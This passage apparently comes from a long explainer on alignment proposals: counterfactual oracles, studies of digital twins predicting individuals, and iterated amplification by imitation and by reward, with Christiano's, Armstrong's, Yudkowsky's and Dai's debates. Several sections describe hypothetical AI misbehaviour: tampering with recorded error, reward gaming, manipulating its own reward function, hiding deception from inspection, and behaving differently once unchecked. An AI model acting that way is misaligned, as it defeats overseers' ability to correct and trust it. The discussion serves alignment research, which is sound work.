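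An expected value can also mislead. If the doctor is equally likely to end the week at 1 or at 9, the oracle will answer 5, a view she would never have reached. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method also allows her to ask for the most likely number and its probability. She would then learn that the result of her week of thought is uncertain, and she would have to make the decision herself.

Dai lists dangers that remain. A system that cannot predict a human exactly might approximate her with something human-like that has different values. Training might also produce a system that tries to minimize its recorded error by any available means. Such a system would behave just like one that tries to match the human's answer until it got a chance to tamper with the record. Dai first thought this form of training ruled out such tampering, but changed his mind when the researcher Alex Turner objected that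 the scoring happens in a physical machine, which a capable system might reach. An unpredictable coin flip therefore does not by itself guarantee that the system has no motive to interfere.

### How well models predict individuals

Christiano wrote about predictors as a future technology. Researchers now routinely build them, often under the name *digital twins*, by giving a language model a record of one person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

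The best-known example is a simulation of 1,052 American adults. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The original headline result of 85% was the model's accuracy in predicting participants' answers divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers after two weeks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this differs from the share of answers the model got right. A revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

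| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

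Predicting people's answers from their age, sex, race and politics is hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. The interview and surveys together close about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently participants repeat their own answers. They therefore provide real information about individuals, but they did not improve predictions in games played for money, where the models behaved more rationally than the people did.

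*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a larger collection of answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins built from it reach 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people match their own earlier answers, but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested. More material does not always help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with a learned summary of which earlier answers bear on which question, and a small model's accuracy on the same data rose from 57% to 62%.

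A model can also be highly accurate while knowing little about the particular person it is predicting. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires for individuals. In many configurations their answers stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low because most people are near it. Such a predictor is least reliable when an overseer would depart from what people usually say, which is when her judgement matters most.

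### From quick answers to long thought

People answer survey questions in seconds. The retest two weeks later shows whether they repeat their quick answers, and nobody asked them to think in between. The studies above therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could predict the doctor's conclusion after her week of deliberation.

An older project tried to predict slower judgements directly. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected some 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Participants estimated whether, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or researched whether a politician's statement was true. Each gave a quick answer, then a second and a third after more time. Ought, a research organisation that took part, likens the task on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* to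 the early distillation step in iterated amplification, where a fast model learns to predict slower human judgements.

People gave their slowest answers after about four minutes on the estimates and eight on the questions about politicians, and these answers were too similar to the quick ones. On the estimates, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.138 for always answering "50%", and it ignored who was answering. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Evans and colleagues judged their own dataset unsuitable for its purpose and recommended tasks that need more thought, with more data from each person. The questions also had correct answers, so even a success would have been little evidence that a method could predict what people conclude they want.

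Predicting how people change their beliefs is a more relevant test. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three comments from Reddit. Six models then simulated each participant. When given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction, though their typical error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. All six failed when they had to infer the starting view from demographic and personality data. The simulated participants' views also changed more often than those of the real participants, and by smaller amounts.

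One consequence also applies to longer deliberation, even though reading three comments doesn't involve long thought. A model that simulates a week of deliberation in steps must start each step from its own prediction of the previous one. This creates a risk that Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift", in which the simulated views move away from the real ones and the model then works from starting points where it is unreliable.

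Groups offer the nearest thing to a test of extended deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a deliberative poll as one that aims to reveal what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it properly. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used the records of real respondents to build 498 agents for each of six models. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

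Among real panellists who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials and 59.2% after a three-day session. In the six simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, but all six finished with a majority for halting. Assuming that the session would change nothing would have predicted the real result better than any simulated panel did. Agents who never saw each other's arguments finished with similar views to those who debated. The models already had information about how the real poll ended, but giving the plant a fictional name made little difference.

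This is a poor result for a democracy in the counterfactual loop, but it doesn't settle the matter for individuals. Each agent had only five facts about its respondent, far less than a two-hour interview provides, and the simulated discussion was thinner than the real one. Jang and colleagues could compare only the panel's overall shares, because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later stages. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the first answers of people in 100 groups who had discussed a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones, so the first answers were not enough for the models to predict who would hold out.

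None of these studies runs Christiano's test, which would compare an AI's prediction with a human's on what particular people conclude after days of thought. Such a test would also need a measure of how consistently a person reaches the same conclusion. Survey researchers can measure this by asking people the same question twice, and they find that people agree with themselves about 80% of the time. But the doctor can't repeat her week of thinking without remembering the first one, so a wrong prediction might come from a flaw in the model or might only show that her week could have ended differently.

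### More time, but the same person

Better models may well close much of this gap, since they will know more about people and about what a week of research would turn up. They would not fix the other of the two kinds of failure Christiano distinguishes. He states the problem in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's record of a $50,000 grant to him for work on the idea. To be safe, the system must not cause harm by predicting its operators wrongly, and to be useful, it must also let them oversee matters that are "too complex for them to reason about unaided". Iterated amplification addresses the second requirement by giving the overseer help from AI assistants.

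Without such help, the counterfactual loop gives a person only more time. If the trading system proposes a contract that no employee of the fund could understand in a month, even a perfect predictor will output the judgment of an employee who is still confused. The oracle's answer to the doctor today will likewise contain any mistake she would talk herself into over her week of thought.

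## Iterated amplification by imitation

In iterated amplification, the overseer gets help as well as time. She splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of an AI model and combines their answers, a step known as *amplification*. Engineers then train a new model to give directly the answer that she and the copies reached together, which is *distillation*. The new model replaces the old one, so she has better help with the next question. If *H* is the human and $M_n$ is the model after *n* rounds, then

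$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, M_n)\big)$$

In the imitation-based version, the new model learns to copy the amplified human's answers. Another version uses reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the amplified human rates highly.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves in a similar way. Its network suggests moves, a slow search finds better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search found. But AlphaZero also learns from who won each game, and someone deciding how to live has no such result to learn from.

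### One question, split up and put back together

Suppose the doctor who is thinking of leaving medicine gets an offer from a public-health institute and has an hour to answer the question "Which of these two jobs do I want?" She acts as her own overseer, and a few rounds of training on her answers to many other questions have produced a fairly good model.

1. She writes down some subquestions, such as "How would my evenings change?", "How much does a lower salary matter to me?" and "What do I enjoy about seeing patients?"
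2. A separate copy of the model answers each one within seconds. The copy that gets the question about patients replies that she likes following the same people for years.
3. This makes her think of another question, "How much of that do I still get at the hospital?" A copy answers that she has had very little of it since her clinic closed.
4. She weighs the answers and writes, "The institute, unless the clinic is about to reopen."
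5. Her question and final answer become a training example, and the next model learns to answer such questions without the intermediate steps.

In an earlier round, the model could not answer the question of what she enjoys about seeing patients, so she had to split that question too, into "Which days at work did I like best this year?" and "What did those days have in common?" The next model learned to give the combined answer, so she can now use that answer to help with a larger question. At the start, the model's answers are useless, so she works alone and the model learns only what she can answer without help.

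### The ideal limit

If every copy were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the result would be *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". A human answers a question with access to a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that human would if she had access to the same machine:

$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in 2016, Christiano calls this the best precise definition he knows of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admits it has plenty of problems. One commenter pointed out that many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them strange. For instance, if everyone in the tree repeated the machine's answer, any answer would satisfy the definition.

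A tree with a bottom avoids this, because the people there have to answer by themselves. Suppose each person works for one hour and asks ten subquestions, and there are four levels below the top. The total is

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}111 \text{ person-hours}$$

or about five and a half years of full-time work. A fifth level would make it more than 55 years. Nobody has to do all this work, because each round of training adds a level. The first model copies the doctor working alone for an hour, the second copies her with ten such helpers, and the fifth stands in for the entire tree. She spends only enough hours in each round to supply examples.

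Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and time. In practice, each level is an imperfect prediction of what the human would say after consulting another imperfect prediction. Christiano distinguishes this from predicting HCH directly, which would generally be more accurate but is harder to build.

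### Who does the deliberating

Each person in the tree thinks for an hour rather than five years. The copy that lists the doctor's best days at work doesn't need to know that she has a job offer, and the doctor at the top reads a handful of short answers without the reasoning behind them. The short time limit removes one worry about Christiano's 2012 proposal, that the hypothetical person might think for so long that her values drift. But an hour is also too short for the changes of mind that people value, such as those that come from living with a decision for a year.

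The doctor's goal is not written down either. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) say that the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. In their example, she is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. She asks about usefulness, cost and risk, and then has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare the benefits. She can also break some of the value judgements into smaller questions. To weigh costs now against costs later, for example, she can ask about interest rates and how much people care about the future for its own sake. The model is supposed to learn these judgements from her answers as it becomes more competent.

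Christiano and his co-authors present amplification as a way around the problem that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values. It needs only examples of what a person does with a question and some partial answers. But the difficulty remains, because someone still has to judge whether she should trust the final answer.

### The experiment of 2018

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* also reports the first experiments with the method, which the three researchers did at OpenAI. They ran four processes at once.

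1. An expert, *H*, answers sample questions with the help of the current model, *X*. It asks a subquestion, reads *X*'s answer, repeats this a fixed number of times and gives a final answer.
2. A second model, *H′*, learns from records of this work to predict *H*'s subquestions and conclusions.
3. *H′* takes over from *H* and answers many more questions with *X*'s help.
4. *X* learns to give the same answers directly.

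*H′* is used to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning to solve the whole problem. Its training never stops, because *X* keeps improving and *H′* must predict how the expert would respond to the new subanswers. *X* learns mostly from *H′* rather than from the expert directly, so it will inherit any mistakes *H′* makes in imitating the expert.

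The questions were five kinds of mathematical puzzle. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after, for example, 20 shuffles. The expert asked where the item would be after ten shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after ten more. Other puzzles involved finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, or the value of a variable at the end of a long chain of definitions.

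*X* learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of them, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations from the expert, depending on the puzzle. Iterated amplification also used about twice as much computing per question.

The expert, however, was a short program that the researchers had written by hand. Each puzzle had a correct answer and a known way of splitting it up, whereas the doctor's question has neither. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. They do show that this kind of training can be stable even though the model learns from a target that keeps changing, with no outside score to correct it.

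According to the paper, imitating a real human expert might require a high-quality language model. Such models were rare in 2018 but are now common, so this obstacle is largely gone. Ought set out to test question splitting with real people. Others still aim to supervise strong models with weaker ones, but without splitting questions. For example, *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models on problems of human-level difficulty and combines their predictions, token by token, to teach a stronger model. It reports better results on harder problems, but no human decides what to ask or how to weigh the answers, so it provides little evidence about deliberation.

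### Can a question about values be split up?

Christiano and his co-authors give several reasons to expect splitting tasks to work. The subanswers only have to help a little, since even a 10% improvement gives the next model something to learn from. The copies can work one after another if a task can't be done in parallel, and they aren't hindered by careers or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps.

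Christiano's own example of a hard case is having people who have never encountered calculus write a good textbook on general relativity, when each of them has only one day. None of them could learn the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who could still write correct sentences about it. He did not know how they could do that. Hubinger raises the similar possibility that some problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

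Parts of the doctor's question may be like this. Questions about salaries and evenings are easy to split up, but judging whether she would recognise herself in the new life might require holding many things in mind at once, and ten separate answers about her identity may not be a substitute. Christiano accepted in 2016 that a day with someone might not be enough to find out what she values, however clever the questioner, because she might need much longer to reflect. He did not consider this an important obstacle, because he thought an AI with only a basic understanding of people's values could still keep them in control, stay competitive with other AI systems, and learn the rest from them later. On that view, the tree only needs to preserve the doctor's chance to find out which job she would want after years of thought.

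### When one in a hundred goes wrong

Suppose each of the 11,111 people in the tree has an independent 1% chance of giving a bad answer. About 111 of them will do so, and the chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{11{,}111} \approx 3 \times 10^{-49}$$

Most ordinary mistakes hardly affect the result. If one copy gets the doctor's commute wrong by ten minutes, she will still choose the same job. Christiano was more concerned about a copy that stops trying to help and gives a harmful answer, which could corrupt every answer that depends on it. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of doing this, their combination fails about 10% of the time, and further rounds can make failure almost certain.

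His reply is *reliability amplification*. Three copies discuss each question and each proposes an answer. They then vote for all the proposals they find acceptable, and the one with the most approval wins, with ties settled at random. If two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two of the three are bad:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

If such a trio replaces every person in the tree, with all three members working from the same subanswers, the chance that every position is sound rises to only about 3.6%. If three trios vote by the same method at each position, it rises to about 99.7%, but this takes nearly 100,000 person-hours plus the time for discussion. Watts and Sokol use a related method with today's models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. Several language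 models vote on whether an output is acceptable, and the system generates new outputs until enough of the models approve one.

In the 2018 experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each additional level of splitting than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. To compensate, the hand-written program for the shortest-route puzzle compared two suggestions for the first step and kept the better one.

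Voting helps only if the copies fail independently. A commenter objected that three identical agents are no better than one, and copies of a single trained model may be nearly identical. Christiano added that the copies need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could mislead the other two. They must also be able to agree on one answer when several would be acceptable. This is hard for questions about values, since two sound copies of the doctor might favour different jobs and leave the bad copy with the deciding vote. He thought the method plausible but not certain, and wrote that without it "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem".

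Even perfect voting would not correct the errors that all the copies share with the doctor. If she always underestimates how much she would miss her colleagues, every copy in the tree will too.

### Good parts and a good whole

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong, who helped devise the counterfactual oracle, criticizes the idea that each round "preserves alignment". A spam filter that can only sort messages is safe, but it might not be if it could also send them. Similarly, showing that the next model is safe with the current model's tasks and powers doesn't show that it will be safe with new ones, as the scheme requires.

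He argues that splitting makes this worse because whether an action is acceptable often depends on context. Killing a pigeon may be acceptable in a city full of them, but not if it is the last male passenger pigeon. A copy that sees only its own subquestion can't tell which case it is in, and giving every copy the full context defeats the purpose of splitting.

His most serious point about deliberation concerns the person at the top. She relies on summaries, and a summary can sway her even if everything in it is true. For example, "You would earn a third less" and "You would still earn more than most people" may both be true of the doctor's new job. A bias shared by the copies is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. If her values conflict or are vague, the wording may even determine what they become. She could lose some of them only because nobody mentioned them at the right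 moment.

Armstrong had based his criticism on a summary of the scheme, and the first commenter regretted that this summary doesn't mention *corrigibility*. In Christiano's usage, a corrigible model tries to help its user and keep her in control, and it doesn't pursue values of its own. A model with slightly wrong values has a reason to manipulate her, but a model that has learned corrigibility slightly wrong may still have none. The commenter warned that this advantage "may well be a mirage". Armstrong answered that corrigibility would not resolve inconsistent values, and Christiano said he didn't see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem for it.

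In a later exchange, Christiano confirmed that by an aligned model he meant one that takes no unaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves this property. The property includes how the successor judges the model after it. Armstrong accepted that each model would pass this property to the next, but found it much less obvious that a human could establish it in the first model. The definition fixes the logic of the argument, but it doesn't determine which of two truthful summaries the doctor should read.

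Yudkowsky (2018) raises a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He imagines people who each live for one day, long enough to learn a little algebra, but who together design software using advanced calculus. If none of them understands the design, he argues, their decency can't affect what the software does. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is optimising for the wrong thing, and that he hopes to combine harmless parts without introducing any such process. He agreed that harmless people could still end up running a harmful process, and proposed to settle the disagreement by experiments on simple tasks.

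Yudkowsky also observed that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, has an exact measure of winning to correct it, while amplification can only reach the conclusions that a person's own thinking would lead to. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as she likes. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time to think.

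### Exact imitation

Yudkowsky began his main objection by praising exact imitation, which he considered the most interesting idea in the scheme. If engineers train a program to solve Rubik's cubes, they can easily check that it does so, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals from the computer's memory chips. An exact copy of a decent person avoids this problem because it has only the properties that person has.

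He doubted, though, that anyone could make such a copy safely. Imitating a great Go player so well that scholars can't tell the difference is harder than beating that player. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could copy a human exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and its builders would need some other way to make it safe. If the copy is inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the doctor. A copy that behaves just like her but is slightly less intelligent is probably harmless, while one that merely passes for her in conversation could differ in any way that people fail to notice.

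Language models have since learned to write convincingly like people without first becoming superintelligent. This weakens the claim that useful imitation must come so late, but convincing imitation is the kind Yudkowsky considered unsafe. Recent digital twins are also far from exact, even for short survey answers.

Christiano replied that he also thought perfect imitation implausible, and that his approach did not rely on it. He would accept copies that are much less competent than the person, provided they are not working towards something else. To check this, an amplified overseer would examine the weaker model's internal workings for hidden aims, and researchers would search for situations in which it might behave badly. Christiano called both tasks hard and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. Hubinger's version of the scheme includes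 a similar check, but he warns that a model that has already become deceptive may learn to hide its deception.

His reply deals with danger better than with accuracy. A clumsy copy of the doctor with no intention of harming her might still tell her to take the wrong job. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that, instead of copying, many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified human and training the model to maximise it.

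## Iterated amplification by reinforcement learning

When the next model is trained on reward, the doctor judges answers instead of writing them for the model to imitate. The current model proposes the answers, other copies of it help her judge them, and the next model learns to propose answers she would score highly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, which announced the 2018 experiments, presented amplification as a way to specify goals without a reward function. This version does have a reward function, but amplification produces it, so nobody has to write it by hand.

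### From answers to scores

Suppose the doctor has accepted the job at the institute and wants a plan for her first year. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The *policy*, which is the model in training, proposes a plan.
2. The doctor splits up the question "How good is this plan?" Copies of the previous model tell her how many evenings it leaves free, what it does to her income and whether she would still see patients. She combines their answers into a score between 0 and 1.
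3. She scores only a small sample of plans. From these scores, a reward model learns to predict what she would give any other plan.
4. The policy proposes many more plans, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely.
5. The trained policy supplies the copies for the next round, so she has better help when she judges its successor.

One way to write the two training steps is

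$$\phi_n = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r_\phi(x,a) - S_n(x,a))^2\big]$$

$$M_{n+1} = \arg\max_{M}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\phi_n}(x,a)\big]$$

Here *x* is a question, *a* is an answer, and $S_n(x,a)$ is the score the doctor gives that answer with help from model $M_n$. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with adjustable settings φ. The first line gives the settings that bring the reward model's predictions as close as possible to the doctor's scores. The second gives the policy whose answers earn the highest predicted score on average.

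The reward model is there because her judgement is expensive. In a 2017 post on this strategy, Christiano imagined an overseer who costs a thousand times as much to run as the policy but judges only one answer in 10,000. If other safeguards slow training by 10%, the total extra cost is

$$10\% + 0.01\% \times 1{,}000 = 20\%$$

Judging every answer would multiply the cost of training by about a thousand.

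### "A very large implicit deliberation"

Issa Rice's comparison of deliberative procedures quotes Christiano's description of a reward function of this kind. The passage appears to come from "An unaligned benchmark", a 2018 post about a powerful system that developers might build with ordinary methods and how amplification could make it safer. The system's *generative model* predicts what its cameras and other sensors would record after a given course of action. A reward function rates these predicted sequences of observations, and the system looks for actions that lead to highly rated ones.

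Ordinarily, the reward function would learn to predict how people judge such sequences. Christiano proposes to train it by amplification instead, using the same internal representations as the generative model, and then to distil it into a network that predicts "a very large implicit deliberation".

Suppose the generative model predicts a video of the doctor at her desk in December, looking cheerful. Someone who only watched the video might rate it highly. An amplified evaluator could ask why she is at work so late, whether she chose to be, and what she gave up that autumn, and could split each question further. The video may not contain the answers, but the generative model may have used them to predict the video, which is a good reason to let the evaluator draw on the same representations. If a full evaluation needed the tree of 11,111 people described earlier, it would take about five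 and a half years of work, but the network would predict the result almost immediately. The deliberation is "implicit" because nobody carries it all out and the network doesn't reproduce its steps.

Rice also takes the word to describe the process rather than the result. The result is explicit, since the reward function assigns a number to every sequence. But Rice wondered whether a reward function is explicit enough to represent someone's values, and classed its output as something people could not understand in the time they have. The doubt seems justified, because the doctor could learn from a score of 0.83 that she is likely to approve of a plan, but not why. She also couldn't check the score against the deliberation it is supposed to predict, because in each round she carries out only the top level herself and relies on earlier models for the rest.

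### One plan in a thousand

A mistake in her judgement has very different effects under imitation and reward training. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 possible plans for the doctor's year. Of these, 900 are ordinary and worth 0.5 to her, and 99 are good and worth 0.8. With her copies' help, she scores all 999 correctly. The last plan puts her on call every night and is worth only 0.2. But it has no evening shifts, and the copy that counts her free evenings looks only at shifts, so she gives it a perfect 1.0.

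If the amplified doctor wrote plans herself and was equally likely to write any of them, she would write the on-call plan once in a thousand times. A model that imitated her would do the same. A policy trained on reward starts by trying plans. After 5,000 random tries, the chance that it has proposed the on-call plan at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{5{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

That plan gets more reward than any other, so training makes it more likely each time it comes up, until the policy proposes almost nothing else. This happens even if nothing in the policy represents the doctor or her mistake.

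One remedy that Christiano has mentioned is to keep the policy close to an imitation of the overseer. Engineers subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$M_{n+1} = \arg\max_{M}\, \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{im}}\big)\Big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's choices depart from those of the imitating model $M_{\mathrm{im}}$, and λ sets how much this matters. The best policy then has the same form as the Boltzmann formula for human choice:

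$$M_{n+1}(a \mid x) \propto M_{\mathrm{im}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,a)/\lambda\big)$$

For the thousand plans, this gives the following results.

| Training | Chance of the on-call plan | Average score | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward, λ = 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reward, λ = 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reward, λ = 0.05 | 35.0% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
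| Reward, λ = 0.02 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A moderate amount of reward training helps the doctor, because it favours the 99 good plans before the on-call plan dominates. After that, the average score keeps rising while the plans get worse. The penalty works if someone chooses λ well, but they can't tell from the scores alone where to stop.

The two methods would no longer differ if the amplified doctor searched as thoroughly as the training does. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that with unlimited computing power both versions perform the same tasks in much the same way. The amplified human could score every possible answer and give the best one, and a model that imitated her would then choose the on-call plan too. Wei Dai objected that an overseer worried about safety might consider only a few answers, and that imitation would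 preserve her caution. He also argued that her search is likely to be safer than the one in reward training, because she can decide for each question how many options to consider and which to avoid, while designers have to fix the limits on training in advance.

Dai's argument seems right for questions like the doctor's. The doctor would be happy with any of the 99 good plans, so she would gain little from an exhaustive search.

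### What imitation cannot reach

The same example shows why anyone would accept the risk. If the copy counted nights on call, the doctor would score all 1,000 plans correctly. Reward training with a small λ would then give her one of the good plans almost every time, with an average worth of about 0.8, while imitation would still average 0.53.

Imitation can also fail when the learner is less capable than the person it copies. Christiano's example is a human who builds a tower of blocks quickly and succeeds 99% of the time. A clumsier robot that stacks at the same speed always knocks the tower over. It should stack slowly, but the human never does, so it has no example to copy. If it were rewarded for towers that stay up, it could discover the slower method.

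Amplification makes this problem worse, because after enough rounds the amplified human will be too capable for the model to copy. Dai suggested that the amplified human could simplify her demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder again as the model improves. Christiano had considered something similar but warned that finding a method within a weaker learner's abilities can be harder than doing the task.

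Reward training may also find ideas that no human would have had. Hubinger argues that if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at producing them, a system trained on approval should outperform one trained on imitation. Christiano thinks that searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is effective, and that a safe AI must be able to do it to keep up with rivals. He told Dai that developers will therefore have to fix the weaknesses in the overseer's judgement anyway.

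This advantage changes the role of the doctor's deliberation. Instead of working out a conclusion herself, as in the imitation version, she decides whether to accept a proposal that training has selected for its appeal to her. Reading it could change what she wants, and her approval would then be weak evidence of what she would have concluded on her own. Hubinger notes that she could instead score answers by how close they come to what she would have done before seeing them. In the limit, this would bring back HCH, the ideal tree of humans. But it would also penalise every good idea she would not have had herself, and those ideas are a main reason for using reward.

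### What the evaluator must know

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer *B* who rewards an agent *A* for producing an output *y*. The overseer wants *A* to maximise the real value *U(y)* but can only give her own estimate, *B(y)*. The two goals coincide for *A* if her estimate is "efficient" relative to it, which one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}[B(y) \mid I_A]$$

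where $I_A$ is everything *A* has to go on. She may make mistakes, but *A* must have no information that would let it predict their direction. The on-call plan breaks this condition as soon as a policy can predict that such plans score too highly.

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail to meet the condition. In an essay on how to set rewards, Christiano imagines an agent that has to draw an original picture but makes a slightly altered copy of an existing one. The agent has to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer may have to compare the drawing with every picture in the world to be sure it is original.

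He suggests letting the overseer see how the agent produced its answer, or training the agent to explain it. An agent trained to explain itself has conflicting aims, because the most useful explanation will sometimes lower its score. Dai added that inspecting the agent's reasoning helps if the agent is working out how to mislead its overseer, but training can also reinforce reasoning about an unrelated subject because it happens to trigger a flaw in her evaluation, and then she would find no plan to deceive her.

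In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), AI researcher Scott Emmons defines this kind of failure by two conditions, neither of which depends on intent. The evaluator overestimates how well things went, and she rates what happened higher than she would have rated the result of the best policy. The on-call plan meets both, since the doctor gives it 1.0 and would have given the best plan 0.8.

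The doctor could protect herself by giving a low score to anything she doesn't understand. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and she would give all of those low scores too, perhaps even with the help of amplification.

The need for information also explains why a decent person's unaided approval might not be enough. One commenter suggested that Christiano's own level of moral reasoning would be adequate, at least until an AI could hand control back to humanity. The reply was that the hard part of judging "what is good" is finding out things like whether the people in a given situation really understand and control it, not the moral part. AI assistants are most promising for that kind of question, and it is less clear that they can help the doctor decide how much her evenings matter to her.

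### Scores and behaviour under pressure

Even if the doctor is well informed, the reward model may predict high scores for plans she would reject. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call such problems *reward gaming*. They think a better reward model can solve them in principle, but they call the uncertainty about whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach. They were somewhat encouraged that agents playing computer games and controlling simulated robots had learned from a reward model without exploiting it. Dai replied that those agents had probably not searched hard enough to find the flaws, so the result might not hold for stronger agents.

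Christiano hopes to make the amplified overseer harder to exploit than the human alone, by a method he calls *security amplification*. He accepts that this removes only weaknesses that came from the human, and leaves those that the learning process introduces. William_S hoped that the overseer could examine each new answer more carefully as the number of answers grows. This would work only if the overseer could expose any given misleading answer with a finite amount of effort. That is plausible for the on-call plan, but less so for a plan that gradually persuades the doctor that she never cared about her evenings.

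For efficiency, Christiano considered training a single model that would also help to score its own answers. Training might then settle into a state where the model manipulates the reward function and is rewarded for doing so. To prevent this, the human would sometimes have to judge answers without the model's help, or with help from an older version.

Finally, the policy has to keep behaving well in situations unlike those in training. A policy that has learned to help the doctor and one that has learned to produce whatever scores well may propose the same plans while she is checking them, then behave differently once they control her calendar. In 2017 Christiano considered this the greatest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". That figure covered only agents that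 learn directly from reward, without extensive planning. He expected systems that plan ahead with a model of the world to be an obstacle, and the system in the passage Rice quotes is one of these.

### Approval and recursive reward modelling

Hubinger analyses a closely related scheme called *approval-based amplification*. It trains each model to maximise the approval of a human who consults the model, and doesn't specify a separate reward model. He adds a second signal, the amplified human's judgment of how likely the new model is to do something catastrophic.

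He then works out where such training would end with unlimited resources. Imitation would lead to a tree that contains only humans, so one can at least ask whether those humans would do the job well. Training on approval would lead to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model. To judge whether this tree is safe, one would have to know how all those models behave, including whether they give the humans convincing but bad arguments. If it takes years to discover that an idea is bad, the system trained on approval might look better than the one trained by imitation until then.

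Leike and colleagues' *recursive reward modelling* also uses trained assistants to improve human judgement. It starts with ordinary reward modelling, in which an agent is trained with a reward model that learns from a user's feedback. When the agent's behaviour becomes too complex for the user to judge, other agents trained in the same way help the user evaluate it. Suppose an agent manages the doctor's whole first year. One assistant might check her finances, and another might interview her colleagues and summarise what they say. The user would have trained each assistant on its narrower job, which should be easier to judge than the whole year.

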